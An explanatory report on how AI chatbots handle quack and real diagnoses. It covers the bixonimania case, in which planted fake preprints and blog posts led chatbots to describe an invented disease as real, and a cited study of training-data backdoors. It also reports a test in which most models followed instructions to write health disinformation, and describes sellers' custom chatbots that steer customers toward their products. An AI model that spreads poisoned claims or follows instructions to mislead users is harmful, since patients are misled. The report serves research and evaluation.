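Food-sensitivity panels can produce a quack diagnosis even when the laboratory test itself works. The laboratory measures immunoglobulin G (IgG), a type of antibody, against dozens or hundreds of foods and reports high readings as sensitivities. But healthy people make IgG to the foods they eat, and one subtype, IgG4, often rises as the immune system comes to tolerate a food. In 2008 a task force of the European Academy of Allergy and Clinical Immunology advised against using IgG4 tests to diagnose food reactions.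 American and Canadian allergy societies have taken the same position.

Testing many foods at once almost guarantees a finding. Suppose a panel covers 100 foods and flags each one by chance 5% of the time. A healthy person would then receive five "sensitivities" on average, and if the readings were independent, the probability of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

The customer pays for the panel and may then give up several harmless foods. Someone who stops eating wheat can also get a false negative on a later test for celiac disease, because that test detects an immune reaction to gluten that fades without gluten in the diet. A low reading on the panel can also mislead, since dangerous food allergies usually involve a different antibody, IgE.

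### The bixonimania experiment

The best-documented case of chatbots repeating a quack diagnosis involves an eye disease that a researcher invented to test AI. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, of the University of Gothenburg, taught students about language models and found that few of them knew where the training text came from. She told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to leave "breadcrumbs" through the whole system. She expected developers to give weight to universities and named researchers, so she invented one of each. She also planted the disease's name in blog posts. The name ends in "-mania", a suffix from psychiatry that no real eye condition would carry.

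The first post appeared on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. The first of two preprints, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on April 26. Its abstract describes a disorder that turns the eyelids pink, links it to blue light and estimates that it affects 1 in 90,000 people. It also claims that a program could detect the disorder with 92% accuracy.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on May 6 and reports a randomized trial in which four weeks of blue light darkened the skin around the eyes. It has the usual parts of a trial report, including p-values and a limitations section. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before Osmanovic Thunström invented the disease. A reader who glanced at the reference list would have thought that other groups were already studying the disease.

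Anyone who read the text would have found the jokes. The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Its funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Other errors take a little more knowledge to spot. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is green to red, and the patients had skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI. At least one of the papers also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

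Chatbots were describing the disease as real by April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light and advised users to see an eye doctor. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Perplexity, a search-based answer service, said the disease affected one in 90,000 people.

Some questions named bixonimania, while others asked about discolored eyelids and blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the model first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, said she spent a lot of time at a screen and mentioned blue-light glasses. The model then suggested other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, and eventually bixonimania.

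A chatbot makes a smaller error if it mentions a false disease at the end of a long list, after the user has supplied most of the disease's supposed features, than if it confirms the disease in its first sentence. The published accounts quote individual answers but give no rate, so they show that several chatbots could repeat the invention, but not how many ordinary users with sore eyes would have been told about it.

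*Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told *Nature* that the company's technology had become better at providing "safe, accurate medical information" (Tangermann, *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*). Google said that the earlier answers came from older models and that its tools encourage users to check sensitive information with professionals (Qazinform, *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*).

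The age of the models only partly explains these errors. In March 2026, nearly two years after the first answers, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann reports that it described the disease as real a few days later. Perplexity was still calling it an emerging disease that month.

The answers improved after the story broke. For Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, a reporter asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. None mentioned bixonimania, and when asked about it by name, all three said it was not a real disease. None of these reports gives the exact model versions, and the companies have since released newer models.

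### Training data or live search

Osmanovic Thunström built the experiment around training data, and she described the results as evidence that the preprints and blogs had entered it. But the versions of ChatGPT available in April 2024 were trained on text from 2023 or earlier, before the disease had a name, which suggests another explanation for the first answers. Copilot, which was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Perplexity, which routinely searches the web, probably found the planted pages when users asked about the disease.

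Copilot's sentence might have been a hallucination, because a model could call any unfamiliar disease "intriguing and relatively rare". But the mentions of blue light and a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 must have come from the planted text or the user's question, because a model would not guess either from the name. The prevalence figure appears in the first preprint, but the Medium post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may also have given it, so the figure alone does not show which page was the source.

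The small number of pages also suggests that the AI systems picked up the disease through search rather than training data. The backdoor attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training corpus, and Osmanovic Thunström planted only a handful. The comparison is loose, because learning a disease's name is a different task from learning a backdoor. But a search engine can return a result from just one page, and a newly invented word has almost no competing pages.

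By 2026 either route was possible, because developers had trained new models on text collected after the pages went up. ChatGPT's two contradictory answers in March might have arisen because it searched the web for one and not the other, or because it picks each token partly at random. Without a record of what the system retrieved, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

About a month after the *Nature* article, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania and got another kind of answer. The reply described the word as unfamiliar and suggested it was a typing error or a joke. A search would have found plenty of news about the hoax, so the model probably answered without searching. The reply is mild evidence that the 2024 pages had no lasting effect on that version, but it is a single answer.

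The correct answers that Straight Arrow News received may have a similar explanation. If the chatbots searched, they would have found articles explaining that the disease was fake. They would then have repeated the correction, as they had once repeated the hoax, without being any better at judging an unfamiliar condition. To test that ability, a researcher would need to invent a new disease that no journalist had exposed.

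An experiment could separate what models learn about bixonimania in training from what they find through search. A researcher would switch search off, ask "What is bixonimania?" without mentioning eyes or light, and compare models whose training text ended before March 2024 with models trained on later text. If only the later models described pink eyelids, they must have learned it in training. The researcher could then switch search on in the older models and see whether the description appeared.

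### From false page to published paper and back

In November 2024, three dermatologists at a teaching hospital in northern India published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. They reported that patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In their discussion they cited the second preprint and described bixonimania, the fake disease, as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, which would explain the difference in screen time they had found.

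The study appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, so the authors, editors and reviewers all let the citation through. The journal retracted the article in March 2026, 16 months after publication and only after a journalist from *Nature* contacted it. According to the retraction notice, three references were irrelevant, including one to "a fictitious disease", and the editors no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. By its own count, *Cureus* had retracted 227 of the 108,394 articles it had published by the end of April 2026, or about 0.2%. That figure includes only the problems that someone noticed and reported.

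The case suggests that a chatbot's errors can feed back into its own sources. A chatbot repeats a false claim from a blog post to someone writing a paper, and a journal publishes the claim. The next search or training corpus picks up the article, and the chatbot can then cite a peer-reviewed source for the same claim.

Some parts of this loop are better supported than others. The preprints clearly reached both chatbots and a journal. But nobody has shown that Banchhor and colleagues learned of bixonimania from a chatbot, and they could have found the preprint through an ordinary search. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the journal article strengthened the models' tendency to treat the disease as real, but she did not report comparing their answers before and after the article appeared.

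Each missing step occurs elsewhere. An audit of PubMed papers by Topaz and colleagues found that citations to nonexistent studies rose sharply as AI writing tools spread, so material invented by chatbots very probably reaches journals. Open training corpora such as The Pile include articles from PubMed Central, where the Indian study also appeared.

The loop is dangerous because copies of one claim can look like independent evidence. Suppose each document that describes a disease as real would triple the odds that it exists, if its author had checked independently. Two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article would together multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, a reader who treated them as independent would put the probability at about 20%. But all five documents go back to one person, so together they should triple the odds at most, which gives a probability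 of about 0.3%. Here they should not raise the odds at all, because that person made the disease up. A system can discount the copies only if it can trace where each document got its claim.

Corrections spread through the loop less easily than errors. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on April 10, 2026, 23 months after posting it. The preprint's page now has a notice about "fabricated and non-authentic content". As with Wakefield's paper, copies of the preprint and the *Cureus* article that entered a corpus earlier still carry no warning.

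Made-up claims were entering the medical literature before chatbots could contribute to the problem. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a healthy man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that investigators believed the case report's images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition with the same name. The journal retracted five other papers with shared authors at the same time. No other paper had cited any of these papers, so the false claim had not yet spread far.

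### What tests of chatbots have measured

No one appears to have published a test of how current models respond to a list of named quack diagnoses, such as adrenal fatigue or IgG food sensitivity. The bixonimania retests come closest, but they consist of a few informal questions about a disease that had just been in the news.

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published a larger audit in *BMJ Open* in 2026. They tested the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek available to the public in February 2025, asking each chatbot ten questions on each of five related subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts judged 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) problematic. They rated 49 answers (19.6%) highly problematic, meaning that a person who followed the advice could come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment.

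The team worded the questions to push the models toward misinformation or bad advice. Half of the answers were problematic, but that rate may not apply to ordinary health questions, which the study did not measure. The result is still relevant to real use because some people do ask leading questions, especially after reading a persuasive page. The companies have since replaced all the versions tested, and the study does not seem to have been repeated with newer ones.

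The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. This fits the pattern in open training corpora, which contain thousands of refutations of some vaccine myths but few of magnet therapy. It also fits an earlier paper, *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, which compared a 2023 version of ChatGPT with the US National Cancer Institute on 13 common myths. Expert reviewers rated ChatGPT's answers 96.9% accurate. The institute's own page debunks all 13 myths. Food-sensitivity panels are more like the nutrition questions, where sellers write much of the text and fewer experts reply.

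A direct test would have to use several kinds of prompt for each diagnosis. One would describe a patient's symptoms without naming the diagnosis, to see whether the model suggests it. Another would ask neutrally whether the condition exists, and a third would come from a user who is already convinced and wants advice on treatment. Researchers would need to repeat each question, with and without search, because a single answer may be largely due to chance. The test should also include rare and contested illnesses, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by rejecting every unfamiliar name.

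### Sellers and custom chatbots

Osmanovic Thunström had nothing to sell, and she consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm. A company that sells a test or treatment earns money each time someone accepts its diagnosis. It can keep publishing pages about that diagnosis for years, without the kind of jokes she planted.

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues measured how often chatbots send users to such companies. They asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The 540 queries returned 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

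The differences between chatbots were large:

| Chatbot | Share of links that led to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six systems could draw on the same web, so the differences between them suggest that the search engine and the rules for selecting sources matter a great deal. The university's account does not give the model versions. The links don't measure accuracy, since an answer can cite a clinic while warning against it, or cite a university and still be wrong. Grok had the lowest share here but did poorly in the *BMJ Open* audit.

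About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy, and they believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, a chatbot may treat a page written to attract search traffic as a medical source. A clinic that sells cortisol tests could use pages about tiredness in the same way.

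Language models have made such pages very easy to produce. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Menz and colleagues used a public model to write 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. The review notes that producing text does not guarantee that people will read it. But a hundred new pages on an obscure diagnosis could outnumber everything that independent doctors have written about it.

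A seller can also offer its own chatbot instead of relying on a search engine. Building one takes little technical skill. The seller rents access to a general model and writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and the user normally does not see. The seller can also add its own leaflets for the model to retrieve. A customer who types in symptoms then talks to a model as fluent as the one behind a major chatbot, but the seller has chosen its reference material and recommendations.

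Modi and colleagues tested how readily models follow such instructions when the purpose is to deceive. They told five models to give false answers to health questions in a formal, scientific style, and 88 of the 100 answers contained disinformation. These included every answer from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta, and 8 of 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Baydili and colleagues caution that the result applies only to those versions and instructions and does not measure the error rate in normal use. The developers have since replaced all five models.

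A company that sells food-sensitivity panels could use a chatbot to mislead customers without instructing it to lie. It could tell the model to recommend its panel to anyone who mentions bloating, and supply a leaflet that explains the results. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply, because the instructions appear harmless. Its answers could also pass a check for hallucination, because every sentence would match the leaflet. Nobody seems to have counted how many clinics and supplement companies run chatbots like this, or tested what they tell people.

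### Illnesses that a model may wrongly dismiss

Greater skepticism would stop some of these errors but could cause others. Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) leaves people exhausted for months or years. Its most characteristic symptom is post-exertional malaise, in which even modest effort makes the illness worse, often a day or more later. No blood test or scan can confirm the diagnosis.

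For decades many doctors doubted that ME/CFS was a physical illness. In 1970 two British psychiatrists attributed an outbreak at London's Royal Free Hospital to mass hysteria, and newspapers in the 1980s called the condition "yuppie flu". In 2015 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that ME/CFS is a serious, chronic disease that affects many systems of the body. Researchers still disagree about its cause.

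They also disagree about treatment. In 2007 Britain's guideline body, NICE, recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps. A large British trial published in 2011 supported it, but patients and some scientists criticized the trial's methods, including changes to its definition of recovery. NICE withdrew the recommendation in 2021, and some specialists objected. A model trained mostly on the earlier papers could advise a patient to push through symptoms that exertion makes worse, even though all its sources would be respectable journals or guidelines.

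A model can't rely on how the text reads to tell ME/CFS from adrenal fatigue. Patients with either diagnosis report severe tiredness and write in forums about physicians who did not believe them. Neither diagnosis has a test that doctors accept, and private clinics sell unproven remedies for both.

Adrenal fatigue is attributed to a specific cause, too little cortisol from worn-out adrenal glands, but studies that measured cortisol did not find a consistent deficit. ME/CFS is diagnosed from a pattern of symptoms that clinicians can check against published criteria, and the diagnosis does not depend on any one theory of the cause. The lack of a blood test for ME/CFS is therefore a gap in knowledge rather than a failed prediction.

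Patients sometimes describe an illness correctly before the medical literature does. People who had not recovered from COVID-19 coined the term "long COVID" on social media in the spring of 2020, but the World Health Organization did not publish a clinical definition until October 2021. During those months, a model that gave weight to journals but little to patients' accounts would have provided little information about a real condition.

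Current models may already tend to discount what patients tell them. In MedMisBench, false claims from a patient changed far fewer answers than claims that cited an authority. That caution is useful when a patient is wrong about a hair test, but it could also lead a model to discount an accurate account of collapsing the day after a short walk. The benchmark did not measure this, because its patients' claims all supported wrong answers. How often current models dismiss ME/CFS, or recommend exercise for it, seems to be unknown.

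A good answer would address the diagnosis and the symptoms separately. If someone asks how to cure adrenal fatigue, the model should explain that the evidence does not support the diagnosis, but still take the exhaustion as seriously as a doctor would. It should suggest tests for common causes and mention Addison's disease if the person is also losing weight or feels faint on standing. It should also ask what happens after exertion, because some people who diagnose themselves with a quack condition have an illness that their doctors missed.

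## How accurate AI diagnoses are, and what causes the errors

Besides giving quack diagnoses, AI models miss real diseases and misjudge how urgent a case is. Many of these errors may be unrelated to unreliable text. To estimate how much harm such text does, researchers need to know how often models are wrong when they work alone and what caused the errors.

### Comparisons with physicians

Models have done best at naming a disease from a detailed written record. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAI models from late 2024, o1-preview and o1, with hundreds of physicians. *Science* published the study in April 2026. By then the title had dropped the word "superhuman" and become *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study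 Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

In the part of the study closest to practice, the researchers used the records of 79 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians and two AI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each produced a differential diagnosis from what the record contained at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them, and they usually couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

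| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage, when the record held the least information, and by three at admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the published study, 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

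Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down the answers, and the model used only those records, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis.

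The researchers also gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and its top suggestion was right in 52%. An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of these cases. On those 70, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. On five cases about treatment and next steps, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians who could use search engines and reference works.

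Other results don't support the word "superhuman". o1-preview did not list a significantly larger share than physicians of the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. It estimated the probability of disease before and after a test about as well as GPT-4. On six unpublished cases, its median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models.

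### Health benchmarks

OpenAI built its HealthBench test with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It covers health conversations in general, including diagnosis. The Decoder reports that it has 5,000 scenarios and 48,000 grading criteria, about ten per scenario, and that GPT-4.1 does the grading. A score of 60 means that the answers earned 60% of the available points, not that 60% of them were right.

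LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists two HealthBench scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026: 60.5 on a version for clinical professionals and 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, a set of more difficult conversations. Both figures come from OpenAI and predate GPT-6 Astra, and the site warns that Anthropic scores the test differently.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compares the model's answers with those of physicians, whom the company asked to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those written by physicians. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the share itself,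 so the fall could be from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%.

These results suggest progress, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and sells the product. HealthBench deducts points only for the unsafe statements its doctors thought to list, so it can miss other bad advice. OpenAI has published no data on what happened to patients who used ChatGPT Health, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026).

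### Questions from patients

Models do worse on the short, vague questions that people type into a search box. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 222 such questions, including "How do I get rid of my headache?", and put them to four public chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified specialist would write, and unsafe if following it could harm the patient.

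Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of problematic answers at 21.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash at 27.5%, GPT-4o at 31.5% and Llama 3.1 at 43.2%. (Fifteen of the Llama answers came from version 3.0.) The share of unsafe answers was 5.0% for Claude, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. At least one chatbot gave a problematic answer to 142 of the 222 questions (64%).

The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. GPT-4o, for example, suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, although water can be fatal to a young infant. It also listed signs of heartburn without checking whether the person might be having a heart attack. Because the chatbots almost never asked questions, the physicians marked a missing question as a fault only if it made the answer problematic.

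Only one physician graded each answer, so the rates depend partly on individual judgment. The researchers suppose that doctors would give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they did not have any doctors answer the same questions. The four companies have since released newer models, which would need to be tested on the same 222 questions to show how much has changed. In Sambara and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-5 still often answered as if patients' false assumptions were true.

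### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Soon after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chatbot could tell how urgently someone needed care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The researchers wrote 60 short patient descriptions and ran each in 16 variants that changed details such as race or access to care. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department at once.

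AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that one AI health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, judging them less urgent than they were, and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. The tool did well on cases of intermediate urgency.

The emergency figure is based on only four vignettes, which produced 33 errors in 64 answers. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The chatbot got 28 of 32 answers wrong on asthma, but only 5 of 32 on ketoacidosis. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, a referee raised the small number of conditions. The researchers had by then added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and the referee observed that the chatbot did quite well on these more typical emergencies.

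The researchers also found that messages directing suicidal users to crisis services appeared unpredictably across 224 answers to seven vignettes. This finding has a broader basis than the emergency figure has for either of the two diseases it covers.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. In response to a similar criticism from a referee, the researchers argued that a chatbot that fails on complete, well-organized descriptions is unlikely to do better on patients' own descriptions. That may be true of a single message, but in a conversation the patient can add missing information.

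In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They gave the same 60 vignettes to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompts, 81.8% of answers fell within the range the first study accepted, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same versions of the vignettes.

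They then rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer either in prose or with one letter. The table shows how many of 12 answers directed the patient straight to an emergency department. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also classified the prose answers, and the table gives a range where their counts differed.

| Emergency vignette | Original prompt | Patient's words, prose answer | Patient's words, one-letter answer |
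|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share under-triaged | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Every prose answer that counted as under-triage still included advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the ketoacidosis case had no laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Because the audit relied on one physician and a small sample, it doesn't establish that the advice was safe.

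The answer format can also push results in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. A single under-triage rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do in use.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. OpenAI opened the product to adults in the United States on July 23 (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), so the February result describes an early version.

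### Why the results differ

Most of the gap between the good results and the bad ones must come from the task and the scoring, not the age of the model. GPT-4o was tested in both Brodeur and colleagues' emergency comparison and Draelos and colleagues' study, within months of each other. Brodeur and colleagues state in their discussion that it outperformed the physicians, yet nearly a third of its answers to patients in the second study were problematic.

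The tasks supply very different amounts of information. A hospital record contains the findings that a nurse or doctor thought worth writing down, so someone has already done part of the diagnosis. A question like "Why have my bowel habits suddenly changed?" gives very little information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models answering in prose triaged correctly 84.7% of the time when the vignette included measurements or test results, and 72.6% when it described only symptoms.

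Measured accuracy depends just as much on how answers are scored. In the emergency comparison, a list could earn full marks if the right disease appeared anywhere on it, even next to several wrong ones. Physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues could fail an otherwise good answer for leaving out one warning, so an answer that named the right disease could still count as unsafe.

Published cases may also appear in the training data, so a model might recall the answer. Brodeur and colleagues checked this by comparing cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's training data ended. o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 34 later cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit from recall. The high score on the six unpublished cases suggests that recall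 is not the main reason for the model's accuracy.

### What could cause the errors

Each possible cause predicts a different pattern of errors and a different remedy.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| False text in training | The same false claim returns when the question is reworded, and pages on the web make it too | Retraining without that text |
| Outdated knowledge | Errors match an older guideline and cluster where advice has changed | Supplying the current guideline |
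| Missing information | Errors cluster in short or vague questions | Asking the patient, or supplying the full history |
| Poor weighing of evidence | The model knows the relevant facts, but irrelevant details or the order of findings change its diagnosis | Making it wait for more findings or check each one |
| Hallucination | Invented details match no source and often change when the question is repeated | Checking each statement against a source |

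Draelos and colleagues mention web misinformation and outdated guidelines as reasons for concern, but they did not trace any answer to either, and their examples show how difficult that would be. Llama suggested putting diluted tea tree oil on crusty eyelids, which can damage the eye. This looks like a home remedy copied from the web, so it is more likely than most of the errors to have come from bad text. The advice to give water to a constipated baby may have a different cause. Drinking more is sound advice for an older child, so the model may have learned nothing false and answered without checking the baby's age.

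False, outdated or otherwise problematic content was more than three times as common in Llama's answers as in Claude's. Both companies probably trained on many of the same web pages, so the difference may come more from filtering and post-training than from what the web contains. All four chatbots omitted important information at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, so this fault is more likely to come from how chatbots answer than from one company's choice of training text.

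A referee for the triage study suggested that ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases because such cases are rare in its training text, and the researchers accepted this as a possible explanation. The problem would then be too little text rather than false text. However, ChatGPT Health did well on stroke and meningitis, which suggests that rarity alone does not explain the errors, unless the training text covers typical emergencies well and unusual ones poorly. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this because, as a commentator told Medical Brief, the company has not disclosed how it trained the product.

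A model's stated confidence is little help in finding its errors, whatever their cause. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

### Evidence that arrives step by step

The best evidence on poor weighing of findings comes from *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers broke 1,050 published case reports into an average of 25.6 findings each and gave them to models one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for the next one or end the case by choosing one of ten possible diagnoses. Three other AI models marked the point at which the findings were enough to rule out the nine wrong options, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

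They then scored the timing of the decision separately from its accuracy. At each step, s is 1 if the evidence is sufficient and 0 if it is not, while c is 1 if the model gives a diagnosis and 0 if it waits. The timing error is:

m = |s − c|

The timing error equals 1 when a model answers too early or waits too long, so a lucky guess after the second finding counts as an error even though the diagnosis is right.

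All nine models tested often answered too early. They were six Qwen models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, including Qwen3.8-27B from 2026, along with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6%. Early answers became more common when the models reasoned at length first, rising to between 94.1% and 99.7% in the seven models tested that way.

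Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. In cases where the models had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient, they gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. When the researchers prevented the models from answering before that point, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points in the cases where a model had originally answered too soon. If a false belief about the disease had caused those errors, waiting for more findings would probably have helped much less.

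Rearranging the findings before the point of sufficiency also changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons. Under Bayes' rule, the order should make no difference if each likelihood ratio accounts for the findings already seen, because the product of the ratios is the same in any order. Some of the changes occurred because a model answered early, after seeing different findings. But outcomes also differed when the model did not answer early in either version and assigned nearly the same probabilities in both.

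Feng and colleagues also added a misleading finding to 318 cases, in weak and strong versions that supported the same wrong diagnosis. When the finding came early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one. Part of the immediate shift toward the wrong diagnosis was reasonable, since stronger evidence for a diagnosis should make it more probable. But the wrong diagnosis kept its extra probability even after all the original findings had been presented, which was an error.

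These misleading findings were about the patient, whereas the sentences in MedMisBench were mostly false claims about medicine. A model that gives too much weight to a stray finding may also trust a seller's web page too much, but the experiment did not test that. The cases came from published reports, and the right diagnosis was always among the ten options. Real patients usually have more common conditions, and the model has no list of diagnoses to choose from.

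A further experiment found that good medical text helped models even though they could often identify the right diagnosis. It added a reference collection that explains how to tell similar diseases apart, and a separate check of the evidence before each diagnosis. Together these raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points in five models. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.8, which had left 59.8% of cases unanswered without them. In a test on 200 cases, removing the reference collection lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, while removing the evidence check lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0 points.

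Errors in weighing symptoms are hard to separate completely from errors caused by unreliable text. A model can learn to give a symptom too much weight because thousands of web pages present it as distinctive, as promoters of adrenal fatigue do with tiredness. Its mistake would look like a reasoning error but would come from its training text.

### Isolating the effect of text quality

The available evidence suggests that unreliable text explains a minority of errors in ordinary diagnosis. The most common fault in answers to patients was failing to ask questions, and waiting for more findings corrected many errors in stepwise diagnosis. Unreliable text probably explains a much larger share of errors involving fringe diagnoses, where promoters write most of the text. Studies based on published case reports can't measure that share, because their answer options are real diseases.

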